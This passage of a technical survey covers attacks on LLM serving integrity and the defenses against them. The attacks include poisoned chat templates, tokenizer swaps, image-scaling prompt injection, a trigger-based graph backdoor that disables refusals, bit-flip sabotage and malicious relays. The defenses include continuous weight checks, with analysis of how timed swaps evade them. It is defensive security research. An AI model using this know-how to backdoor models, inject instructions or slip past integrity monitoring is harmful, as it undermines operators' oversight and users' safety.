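They doubt that this would work on a large scale, because many organizations customize their templates, for example to add safety instructions, and the tool would flag every such change. This is a problem for a website that hosts other people's models, but much less so for an operator, who can review one template, approve it and record its hash. Even for a website, the work may be manageable, since the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

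Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the completed scan of the one they documented raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, so they don't flag a template that only has an extra condition. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, said that users were responsible for reviewing what they download. Wang and colleagues also got altered templates past Hugging Face's scans. When they asked a language model to review the templates, it caught only a small fraction.

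Signing the whole release, as in the manifest described earlier, would let a load-time check catch much of this. It works against a poisoned download, which is the attack both teams studied, because the altered template is already in the file when the server loads it at 09:00 and is loaded again after every restart.

vLLM keeps the chat template in the API server's memory, so editing the file has no effect until the server restarts. An intruder who wants to change the template after the server has started has to alter the copy in memory or restart the server with a different template. A change in memory, like a patch to the loaded weights, would not show up in a second hash of the files and would disappear at the next restart.

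Neither team tried this on a live server, but it should have the same effect on answers, because the server runs the template for every request. It may also be easier than patching weights, since a template is a short program in ordinary memory and the intruder doesn't need access to the GPU. An operator could look for such a change by logging the text the template produces as well as the user's message. The hidden instruction would appear in the log whenever someone used the trigger, unless the intruder had also tampered with the log.

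### A tokenizer that swaps words

An attacker can also change the numbers that the tokenizer assigns to text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* (June 2024) gives an example using BERT, an older language model whose vocabulary assigns 9772 to "deny" and 3499 to "allow". The attacker changes the number for "deny" to 3499. When a user writes "deny all unauthorized users", the model then receives the numbers for "allow all unauthorized users".

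The weights are still correct, and the model still treats 3499 as "allow", as it learned to do in training. The attacker can also tamper with the conversion back into text, so that the user sees "allow" when the model correctly chose "deny".

Before the server loads the tokenizer, the attacker must either get write access to its file or to the directory where the server caches it, or make the server use a different directory. NVIDIA suggests that an attacker could do this while the server's container is being built, or with a script that runs at startup. As with the template, editing the file after loading has no effect until the server loads it again.

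In *Tokenizer Tampering* (2026), Divyanshu of the security company HiddenLayer applied the idea to agents. Each attack on the language model Phi-4 changed one entry in the vocabulary. One edit sent the agent's web traffic through the attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command into one that deleted a file. A third added a tool call to every legitimate one, and the added call could send out passwords and keys. The method works with three common model formats, including GGUF. Models fine-tuned from the tampered one inherit the fault, because fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary.

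Neither account gives success rates. The same number always becomes the same text, but the attacker still has to predict which tokens the model will use. A swapped word has no trigger, so every request containing "deny" goes wrong, and ordinary testing is more likely to reveal the swap than to reveal a template backdoor. An attacker could reduce the risk of discovery by choosing a rarer token.

A load-time check that covers the tokenizer's file would detect these edits. NVIDIA recommends verifying the file both in storage and while the system is running, because a server might load a different cached copy from the one the operator checked. It also warns against logging only text. If a user wrote "deny" and the model did the opposite, a text log would give no clue why, but a log of the token numbers would.

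### Images that change when they shrink

Many image models accept only one size of picture, so the server shrinks larger ones. Suppose a user sends an image of 896 by 896 pixels to a model that takes 224 by 224. The simplest method, nearest-neighbor sampling, divides the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and copies one pixel from each, so the model receives only one pixel in 16. An attacker can draw a second picture on those pixels and leave the rest unchanged, so that a person looking at the full-size image sees a cat, for example, while the model receives a picture of a dog.

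Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which resizing methods are vulnerable. For a square image, the share of pixels that affect the result, *r*, has an upper limit:

*r* ≤ (*σ* / *β*)²

Here *β* is the factor by which each side shrinks, and *σ* is the width in pixels of the area the method uses to compute each output pixel. Nearest-neighbor sampling has *σ* = 1, so at *β* = 4 the limit is 1/16. For bilinear scaling, with *σ* = 2, the limit is 1/4. For bicubic scaling, with *σ* = 4, it is 1, which leaves no unused pixels to disguise the attack.

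Bicubic scaling isn't always safe, however. Two of the three libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow, keep the width of the sampled area fixed, so an attacker can start with a larger image to make scaling ignore more of its pixels. At *β* = 8, bicubic scaling in these libraries uses at most a quarter of the pixels. The third library, Pillow, widens the sampled area as the image gets larger, except in nearest-neighbor sampling.

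To make the attack image, the attacker starts with an innocent picture *S* and a target picture *T*, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the shrunken image match the target:

minimize ‖Δ‖², while every pixel of scale(*S* + Δ) stays within *ε* of *T*

The attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. Quiring and colleagues tested this on 600 image pairs with VGG19, an image classifier. The classifier recognized the hidden picture for nearly every library and method. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear scaling. The researchers also showed attack images to 36 people. When each side shrank by a factor of more than 5, the participants didn't notice most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always saw the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

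Quiring and colleagues proposed two defenses. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each square, which forces an attacker to change so many of them that the hidden picture shows. The other defense replaces each pixel that the resizing method will use with the median of its neighbors. The median filter restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attack images and rarely changed the answer for untouched images. Both defenses withstood attackers who knew about them. A follow-up paper, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), reported that software can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture.

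When the researchers' university announced the first study (TU Braunschweig, 2020), nobody had reported a real attack. Five years later, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) demonstrated attacks on several commercial products, using images that hid written instructions instead of another object. In one case, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using its models from a command line. The model read instructions in the shrunken version and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

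The user had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications, and this theft also depended on a default configuration that approved every action without asking. Trail of Bits also succeeded against Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and Vertex AI Studio. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so the user couldn't see what the model was reading.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the image the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before any sensitive action. It doesn't consider a safer resizing method a reliable fix.

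A newer paper, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), supports this doubt. Its attack uses an image generator trained to draw textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, that contain hidden writing. Models usually don't read the writing at 512 by 512 pixels but can read it at 64 by 64. Averaging doesn't remove the letters because they are part of the scene's broad pattern, not a few chosen pixels. In a separate test of defenses, area scaling and a median filter each left the success rate at 67%, compared with 68% without a defense.

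However, the attack depends on severe shrinking. Zhao and colleagues tried 300 images on four commercial models and counted a success only if the model missed the hidden text at full size but read it after shrinking. The average success rate was 59% at 64 pixels per side, 18% at 128 and 6% at 336. Web-browsing agents acted on the hidden instructions in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline. Attackers who can query the target model may get it to respond to hidden text more often. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted their images using the target's answers and reported an 84.5% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

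Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, which compares what a model reads in the full-size image with what it reads in nine smaller versions. It rejects an image if text appears consistently only in the smaller versions. This cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean test images. After one round of adapting to the detector, the attack succeeded 15% of the time. ScaleGuard has to examine ten versions of every image, and the researchers didn't measure the delay this adds.

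An attacker only needs to get an image to the model to carry out an image-scaling attack. The weights, template and resizing code are all exactly what the operator approved, so no integrity check would detect the attack, however often the check ran. Load-time checks were never meant to stop malicious input. But someone with access to the server could also tamper with the system by replacing area scaling with nearest-neighbor sampling, which would make a safe system vulnerable to this attack. A hash of the weights would not detect that change.

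### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, causing it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorized modification to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

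Users spotted the odd answers, and Grok was back to normal after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. They noticed because the answers were conspicuous. An instruction that applied only after a trigger phrase might have lasted much longer.

xAI said that the change had bypassed its existing review process for prompts, Neowin reported, but it didn't identify the person responsible. It also didn't explain how the person got such access or why nobody at the company noticed at first. Getting around an internal review suggests an insider, though a stolen account could give an outsider the same access. It was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok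 kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. These explanations all come from xAI itself.

xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) confirmed that it published the prompts. When Grok 4 later gave undesirable answers about its surname and its opinions, xAI changed the prompt again and posted the new wording on GitHub, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

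The extra review addresses the most likely cause, but xAI already had a review process and someone got around it. A stronger control would make the server refuse any prompt without a reviewer's signature, which would extend the load-time check to the prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders compare it with Grok's behavior, but it doesn't prove that the server is using that prompt. A customer would need evidence from the machine itself, such as an attestation report that covers the prompt.

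## Changing what is computed and returned while the weights stay intact

A model's answer depends on the code that does the arithmetic, the rule that chooses each token, and every program that handles the answer on its way to the user. An attacker who changes any of these can change the answer without altering the input or the weights.

### One instruction in a math library

While a model runs, the GPU's memory holds both the weights and the code that does the arithmetic. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library supplies much of this code, including matrix multiplication. The library contains branches, which are instructions that jump to another step when some condition holds. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer to gain access to all of the GPU's memory, then replaced a single branch in the library with an instruction that does nothing, so the program never jumped.

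One change to a library used by five image classifiers reduced their accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers still returned valid categories, and their running times changed by less than 7%.

The attacker first has to find the right branch. The library's code contained 5,436 of them, and Lin and colleagues spent 24 hours altering random ones without finding any that damaged every model. They then switched off sections of code to see which ones affected accuracy. This narrowed the search to 25 branches, and the whole process took less than two hours. An attacker can do it in advance and needs to know the victim's versions of cuBLAS and PyTorch (a common machine-learning framework), but not the model's weights.

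Lin and colleagues describe the attack as stealthier than changing weights. The cause is harder to find, because users can't inspect code in GPU memory and a checksum of the weights would still match. But any short accuracy test would show that the classifier was guessing. Lin and colleagues didn't look for a branch that would cause rarer errors or ones the attacker could choose. The attack also needs a program running on a vulnerable card with ECC off.

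### Faults in the code that directs the GPU

Many servers use just-in-time compilation, which turns a model's operations into faster GPU programs while the server runs and saves them for reuse. vLLM does this by default. At each step, code on the CPU selects a saved program that fits the request and sends it to the GPU. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked this CPU code.

A single bit flip can reverse a decision in the server's code. On common processors, the instructions for "jump if less or equal" and "jump if greater" differ by one bit. If that bit flips, the server takes the wrong path but may not crash. If the wrong path skips work that the GPU should have done, the model outputs gibberish. If the server wrongly rejects a suitable saved program, it falls back on a slower method and produces the correct answer late.

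Wang and colleagues used an automated search to rank 36,861 branches in PyTorch's compiler, then tested the top 20 for each of two effects, gibberish output and long delays, on four language models. Five branches produced gibberish and ten caused delays in at least one model. Five of those ten slowed all four models, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the server runs.

They then carried out the attack with Rowhammer on a machine with ordinary DDR4 memory, no ECC and one GPU. They flipped a bit in the CPU's memory and didn't need access to the GPU's. One flip increased the time Qwen3-8B took to produce the same answer from 0.85 to 106 seconds. The other three models slowed down by a factor of about 97 to 106. In the gibberish version, Qwen3-8B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample text, rose from 9 to 2,524. It rose even more for the other models.

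Wang and colleagues also tried two defenses designed for bit flips in weights. One of them, LM-Fix, monitors a running model's weights and repairs them. In a test on a small model, it found and repaired all four weights that the researchers had corrupted. It did not stop the attacks that caused gibberish or delays, because those attacks did not change the weights.

This is evidence of sabotage more than of quiet manipulation, because an operator would notice gibberish or a hundredfold delay. The attacker also needs to run a program on the same physical machine, which must have memory that Rowhammer can affect. But the damage could outlast a restart, because the altered code is in the operating system's cached copy of a library file, which a restarted server might load again.

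### A backdoor in the computation graph

A computation graph lists a model's operations and how they connect. Some file formats store the graph with the weights, including ONNX, which developers use to move models between programs. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) hid a backdoor in this graph.

Schulz and colleagues built a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier research had found that whether a model refuses such a request depends largely on one direction in its internal values. The team located this direction by running 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through the model and comparing the average values for each group. They then added operations to the model's computational graph that check the prompt for the trigger phrase and, if it is present, adjust the internal values along that direction. Otherwise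 the values pass through unchanged.

Schulz and colleagues tested Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. Before the change to the graph, neither model complied with any of the harmful test requests. After the change, when the trigger was present, Phi-3 mini complied with 62% of them and Llama 3.2 3B with 70%. Response time rose by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds. The researchers say ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they give no accuracy scores, and both models are small. They also cite an earlier demonstration in which a change to the graph made Phi-3 mini output a fixed phrase whenever a trigger appeared, so the method can do more than bypass refusals.

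As with a poisoned chat template, the attacker changes the model's files before the server loads them. A hash of the weights alone would still match. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. A signed manifest of the complete release would do this. Formats such as safetensors don't store a graph, so the server's code determines the order of operations, and an attacker would have to edit that code instead. A manifest of the model's files might not cover it.

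### Same model, different answer

An attacker can also change how the server uses the model's scores to choose a word. Suppose a system that screens loan applications must write one of three words, and the model scores "approve" at 2, "review" at 1 and "deny" at 0. The table shows how often the server would choose each word under the usual sampling formula.

| Change made after the model computes its scores | "approve" | "review" | "deny" |
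|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Add 3 to the score for "deny" | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| Raise the temperature to 5 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Discard the highest-scoring word | 0% | 73% | 27% |

The weights and the model's scores are the same in every row. Adding to a score gives the attacker the most control, while a higher temperature produces more wrong answers that look like ordinary randomness. A changed token affects everything after it, because the model continues from the text so far. For example, once the server has chosen "deny", the model may write plausible reasons for the denial.

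As with the altered chat template, an attacker could avoid detection by applying the change to only one customer or only when a trigger appears.

### Servers that accept score-processing code

SGLang has an option that lets a client include code in a request for a logits processor, which changes the model's scores. In May 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) warned that SGLang unpacks this code without checking it, so a remote attacker who hasn't logged in can take over the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-535* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

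The option is off by default, but according to Antiproof, which found the flaw, SGLang's documentation recommended turning it on for two popular models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. CERT/CC says the server must be running in its image and video generation mode to be vulnerable, whereas Antiproof says only that the option must be on and the attacker must be able to reach the server. Antiproof's version seems more likely because DeepSeek-R1 is a text model. The maintainers hadn't responded to either organization by the time of the notice, and no patch was available.

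An attacker who got in this way could install a processor that changes the scores for every user, although neither organization reports that this has happened. The attacker could also read messages or replace the weights, as with the earlier SGLang flaws. Changing the scores would be harder to detect than replacing the weights if the operator checks only the weights.

### Tool calls, filters and relays

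Attackers can also target the parsers and filters that handle the finished text. If the model tells a coding agent to install a software package, an altered parser could substitute the name of a malicious package, and the agent would install it because the call would still be in a valid format. An altered filter could let through answers the operator wanted to block, or delete a warning from an answer.

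The best measurements of this kind of tampering come from outside the server, at relays. A relay, also called a router, passes requests from a user's application to a model provider and passes the answers back. Developers use relays to reach several providers through one account, to pay less, or to get models that aren't available in their region. Encryption doesn't protect the user from the relay because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the user's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a separate one to the provider. The relay therefore handles everything as readable text, and the user's application can't tell whether it received the provider's answer or a substitute.

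In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two relays used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could have missed them. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoys to see what traffic would arrive. They collected 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found 401 sessions in which the agent was already running autonomously, so an altered command could have run before anyone saw it. The developer and writer Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that, according to the full study, no major provider signed its tool calls and none of the four agent frameworks tested checked responses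 for alterations.

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked every question five times, both through the relay and through the official service.

Nine of the 20 relays differed significantly in accuracy from the official service. In the worst case, a relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model. Seven of the nine charged less than the official price, but the difference between cheap and expensive relays could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

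These results don't prove that the relays substituted a cheaper model. Added instructions, different settings or extra refusals could also lower the score. A normal score doesn't rule out substitution either. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that used the cheaper GPT-6 Luna for a quarter of its "Astra" answers, their test flagged it only 4% of the time. They also retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag.

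Other findings were harder to explain as ordinary variation:

- Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. One relay accounted for 24 of these 30 calls, and none appeared in the second round.
- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same requests. A hidden system prompt could explain this, and so could false accounting. At the one relay where Wu and colleagues could check the bill, the customer paid for the extra tokens.

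Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless requests about code and software setup. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if one paid relay in 28 inserts malicious code, a sample of 20 would contain no such relay about half the time. They also sent single requests without real tools or credentials, which might not have triggered an attack.

A relay could alter a provider's answer even if the provider had perfectly verified its weights, template and code inside an enclave. The simplest precaution is to connect to the provider directly. For users who need a relay, Wu and colleagues recommend that the application itself reject any tool call the user hasn't permitted. This wouldn't stop a relay from maliciously changing a call that the user does allow.

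### The LiteLLM packages

Companies can also run their own relay with open-source software such as LiteLLM. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained the attacker's code in the proxy server, which passes requests and answers between users and models. The code was designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them to an outside address.

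LiteLLM doesn't report that the attacker's code altered any answers, but the code was in a component that handles prompts and answers, so it could have altered them.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI (2026) counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI estimates that developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40% to 50% of installations automatically take the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specifies exact versions of its packages.

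An operator could therefore broaden the load-time check by recording hashes for the entire software image, including the libraries, parsers, filters and launch settings, and refusing to start the server if anything differed. This would detect a parser edited on disk or an unapproved LiteLLM package, but not the changes that GPUBreach and JITterFlip make in memory after startup, or anything that an outside relay does.

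### Anthropic's serving faults

A hash also can't show that approved code works correctly. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some answers from its Claude models worse. These were accidents, not attacks. They are still useful evidence, because they show how long a large provider can take to find a problem outside the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong:

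- *Routing.* From August 5, a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across servers made this worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- *Token probabilities.* From August 25, a configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
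- *Sampling.* A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a fault in a compiler. The server sometimes discarded the most probable token, much as if the loan system could no longer choose "approve". Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

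Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault appeared. Its evaluations hadn't detected the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The sampling fault was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

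Anthropic attributes the decline entirely to its infrastructure, so repeated hashing of the weights would probably have found nothing. Deliberate tampering could be harder to notice than these faults, since an attacker could confine it to requests that contain a trigger. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their complaints had prompted the investigation.

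## The view that weights must be checked continuously

An open update function, a direct write to memory or Rowhammer can change a model's weights after they have passed the load-time check. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their BadEngram verifier can't detect such changes. People who favor continuous verification see this as a defect of every load-time check, because the GPU reads the weights again for each new token. A match at load time is good evidence that the weights were intact for the first answer, but weaker evidence for each later one. The obvious remedy is to keep checking the weights for as long as the server uses them.

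Continuous designs differ in how often they check the weights and how much they check each time. A program can hash all the weights once a minute, test a few random layers every few seconds, or check each block of weights when the processor reads it.

### RADAR: a quick checksum at every use

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built an early defense against an attack that searches for the most damaging bits to flip. Ten flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%. More than 90% of the chosen flips hit a weight's top bit, usually turning a number near zero into a large one. RADAR looks for this type of damage in models with 8-bit weights, which are whole numbers from −128 to 127:

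1. Before deployment, a program divides each layer's weights into groups (of 512, for ResNet-18) and adds up each group to get a sum *M*.
2. It keeps two bits of information about the sum, ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2, and stores them in the processor's own memory, out of Rowhammer's reach.
3. Whenever the processor fetches a group from main memory, it recalculates the two bits and compares them with the stored ones.
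4. If they differ, it replaces every weight in the group with zero and carries on.

Suppose a group has only four weights: 5, −3, 12 and 7. They add up to 21, so both bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of the 5, it becomes −123 and the sum becomes −107. Both bits are now 1, which reveals the change.

Two flips in opposite directions could cancel out in a group's sum. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. With these measures, it detected 9.6 of 10 flips on average in ResNet-18.

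Setting 512 weights to zero changes most of them only slightly, because they were already close to zero. After the ten-flip attack, zeroing brought ResNet-18's accuracy back to 61%, still nine points below the original. *Crossfire* (2025), which presents a later defense, notes that zeroing does more harm as the number of flips grows, because it also deletes undamaged weights. An operator with a clean copy would do better to reload the model after a mismatch than to zero the weights.

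RADAR added 0.58% to ResNet-18's running time, or 1.83% when it grouped scattered weights together. A standard error-detecting code added about 10%. These times come from a simulated computer with eight small Arm cores, not from a GPU.

The method has low overhead because it ignores most small changes. If the attacker changes the 5 in the example to a 9, the sum is 25 and both bits are still 0. In general, a change of 4 alters the stored bits only about 3% of the time. A patch that made 100 such changes in different groups would still set off at least one alarm about 96% of the time, so RADAR is better at detecting large patches than small ones.

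According to *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), an attacker can get past RADAR by avoiding the top bits, and protecting every bit would raise the time overhead on the small ResNet-20 to about 40%. Li and colleagues had already reported that an attacker limited to the second-highest bit needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and that storing a third bit for each group would detect those flips too.

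### Hashing the weights on the GPU

A cryptographic hash would also detect small changes, but it is slow to compute on a CPU, so Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing on the GPU. A GPU can read its memory at 1 TB per second or more, about ten times as fast as a CPU reads its own. It also already holds the copy of the weights used for inference. Checking that copy shortens the check-to-use gap because the weights don't have to be moved between the check and the computation.

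The GPU splits the weights into blocks, and thousands of small processing units hash them at the same time. It then combines the hashes into a Merkle tree and compares the root with a trusted value. In one example, Spoczynski and Melara's software repeats the check every 30 seconds. Because the copy in GPU memory can legitimately differ from the published files, an operator would have to record the trusted value after a load known to be clean.

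*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) is the better source for measured speeds. Gan and Ghodsi tested five models, the largest of which was GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. On an RTX A6000, the card used in the Rowhammer attacks, their fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function.

With the full 269-fold speedup, the 26-second hash would take about a tenth of a second. At that rate, each of four GPUs could hash its 35 GB share of the 140 GB model in about 0.4 seconds, and a check every minute would use less than 1% of the GPUs' time. This is a rough estimate, since the 140 GB model is about 16 times the size of anything Gan and Ghodsi tested, but it suggests that computing time is no longer a strong argument against repeated hashing.

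Memory could be a tighter limit. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, and the simplest way to hash them is to copy them into one continuous block first. A 48 GB card holding a 35 GB share of the model would not have room for that copy. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest method avoids the copy by hashing each layer where it is, which took only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

Neither paper demonstrates a complete defense for a running server. Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering that happens before the weights reach GPU memory. An operator could run their check again later, but Gan and Ghodsi didn't test it on a model altered during service.

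Spoczynski and Melara include tampering after the integrity check among their threats, but parts of their published design could allow it. Their sample loader hashes the model file and then opens it again to load the model, so an attacker could replace the file in between. For a model too big for the GPU's memory, their procedure loads, hashes and discards one piece at a time, so the GPU must read the data again before computing with it. Hashing the exact copy that the GPU will use, and keeping that copy in place, would solve both problems.

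### AttestLLM: testing a few layers at a time

A device can also check only part of the model each time. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for manufacturers that install language models on phones and similar devices. It is meant to detect whether someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller, has replaced the approved model with another. The enclaves on these devices typically have only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory. Zhang and colleagues enlarge this to 512 MB, which is still too little for most language models, so the model runs outside the enclave and the enclave tests a few layers at a time.

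The test looks for a watermark, in this case a hidden pattern in how each layer responds to secret inputs:

1. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer adjusts every layer slightly. When a layer processes the secret inputs, multiplying its output by a secret matrix now gives a chosen string of bits, about 20 per layer on average.
2. On the device, a timer in the enclave starts a check after every 100 tokens.
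3. The enclave picks a few layers at random, such as 4 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B, and receives copies of them.
4. It runs the secret inputs through each copy and decodes the bits.
5. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device.

Someone could run an unapproved model and hand over the genuine layers only for testing. To prevent this, a hypervisor (software that runs beneath the operating system) tracks the running model's memory and stops the model if anything modifies that memory.

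Zhang and colleagues tested six language models with 1 billion to 15 billion weights on an Arm board with 16 GB of memory. The check passed all the watermarked layers and none of the others. When the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, all four failed. The checks increased the average time per token by 8% to 9%. Running the whole model inside an enclave took about six to seven times as long as running it normally.

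A watermark is less sensitive than a hash. When Zhang and colleagues retrained every layer of the Llama model, each layer's watermark had at least one wrong bit, but 85% of the watermark bits were still correct. A patch to a handful of weights might therefore leave all of a layer's watermark bits unchanged. Zhang and colleagues didn't test patches that small, or single bit flips, because they were mainly concerned with replaced models. An operator who wanted to detect any tampering could have the enclave hash the chosen layers instead.

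### How long can a change go unnoticed?

Testing a random sample saves work but delays detection. If a model has *L* layers, an attacker alters *t* of them, and each check picks *k* at random, the chance that *r* checks in a row all miss the change is

( C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*) )^*r*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the attacker alters 4 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Each check misses 61% of the time, but ten checks all miss only 0.7% of the time. The result depends heavily on the number of altered layers. If the attacker alters just one, ten checks all miss 31% of the time.

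Suppose the 140 GB model has 80 layers, the attacker alters one, and each check picks four at random. A single check misses the altered layer with probability 76/80, or 95%. With a check after every 100 tokens, the attacker's chances of going undetected are as follows.

| Checks while the change is in place | Tokens produced | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 60% |
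| 20 | 2,000 | 36% |
| 45 | 4,500 | 10% |
| 90 | 9,000 | 1% |

On a busy server, sampling would detect a permanent change within minutes, but it works poorly against an attacker who swaps in altered weights for one short answer and then restores the originals. To detect a swap lasting ten checks 99% of the time, each check would have to cover 30 layers instead of four, or 7.5 times the work.

Even checking every layer each time can miss a brief change to the weights. If a server hashes all its weights once a minute, a 20-second swap that starts at a random moment has a two-in-three chance of falling between checks. An attacker who knows the schedule can time every swap to avoid them.

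Small connected devices have the same problem, because malware can install itself, act and then erase itself between checks. In a simple example from *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020), a device that checked often enough to detect all such malware would spend almost 80% of its processor time on checking. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) adds that checking the devices in a network at different times leaves a further gap. Similarly, if the server checked a model split across four GPUs one GPU at a time, an attacker could restore the weights on one GPU just before its turn and alter the weights on a GPU that had already passed.

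Only some attackers can make a temporary swap, because it requires writing exact values twice. They can do this through an open update function or with the full access to GPU memory that GPUBreach provides. An attacker who relies on Rowhammer alone probably can't reverse a flip on demand, so repeated checks should eventually detect it.

### SILK: checking data whenever the chip reads it

In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the block-by-block checking of dm-verity to everything an AI chip reads from its external memory, leaving an attacker no interval in which to make a temporary change. They trust the chip but not the memory, the memory controllers or the connections between them. They assume an attacker can read, alter, reorder or replay any data outside the chip.

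The usual tool for this is a message authentication code, a short value computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't produce a valid code for altered data. But the chip has to fetch the codes as well as the weights. Using one code for each small block adds a lot of data, while using one for a large block makes the chip wait for the whole block before computing. SILK reduces both the extra data and the wait by hiding short checks inside the weights.

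Software adds the checks while it quantizes the model, for example to 4 bits per weight:

1. It divides the weights into units of 512. The lowest bit of each weight can change with little effect on the model.
2. It computes a 36-bit target for the unit from the secret key, the unit's other bits and all the earlier units in the same segment.
3. It flips some of the unit's lowest bits so that certain secret combinations of them match the target. It chooses flips that do little harm and adjusts later weights to compensate.
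4. It includes the unit's final lowest bits when it computes the next unit's target. After 32 units, it adds a separate 128-bit code that covers the whole segment.

As a much simplified example of the third step, suppose the target is a single bit that requires the lowest bits of the first and third weights to add up to an odd number. If both are 1, the software flips whichever bit affects the model less.

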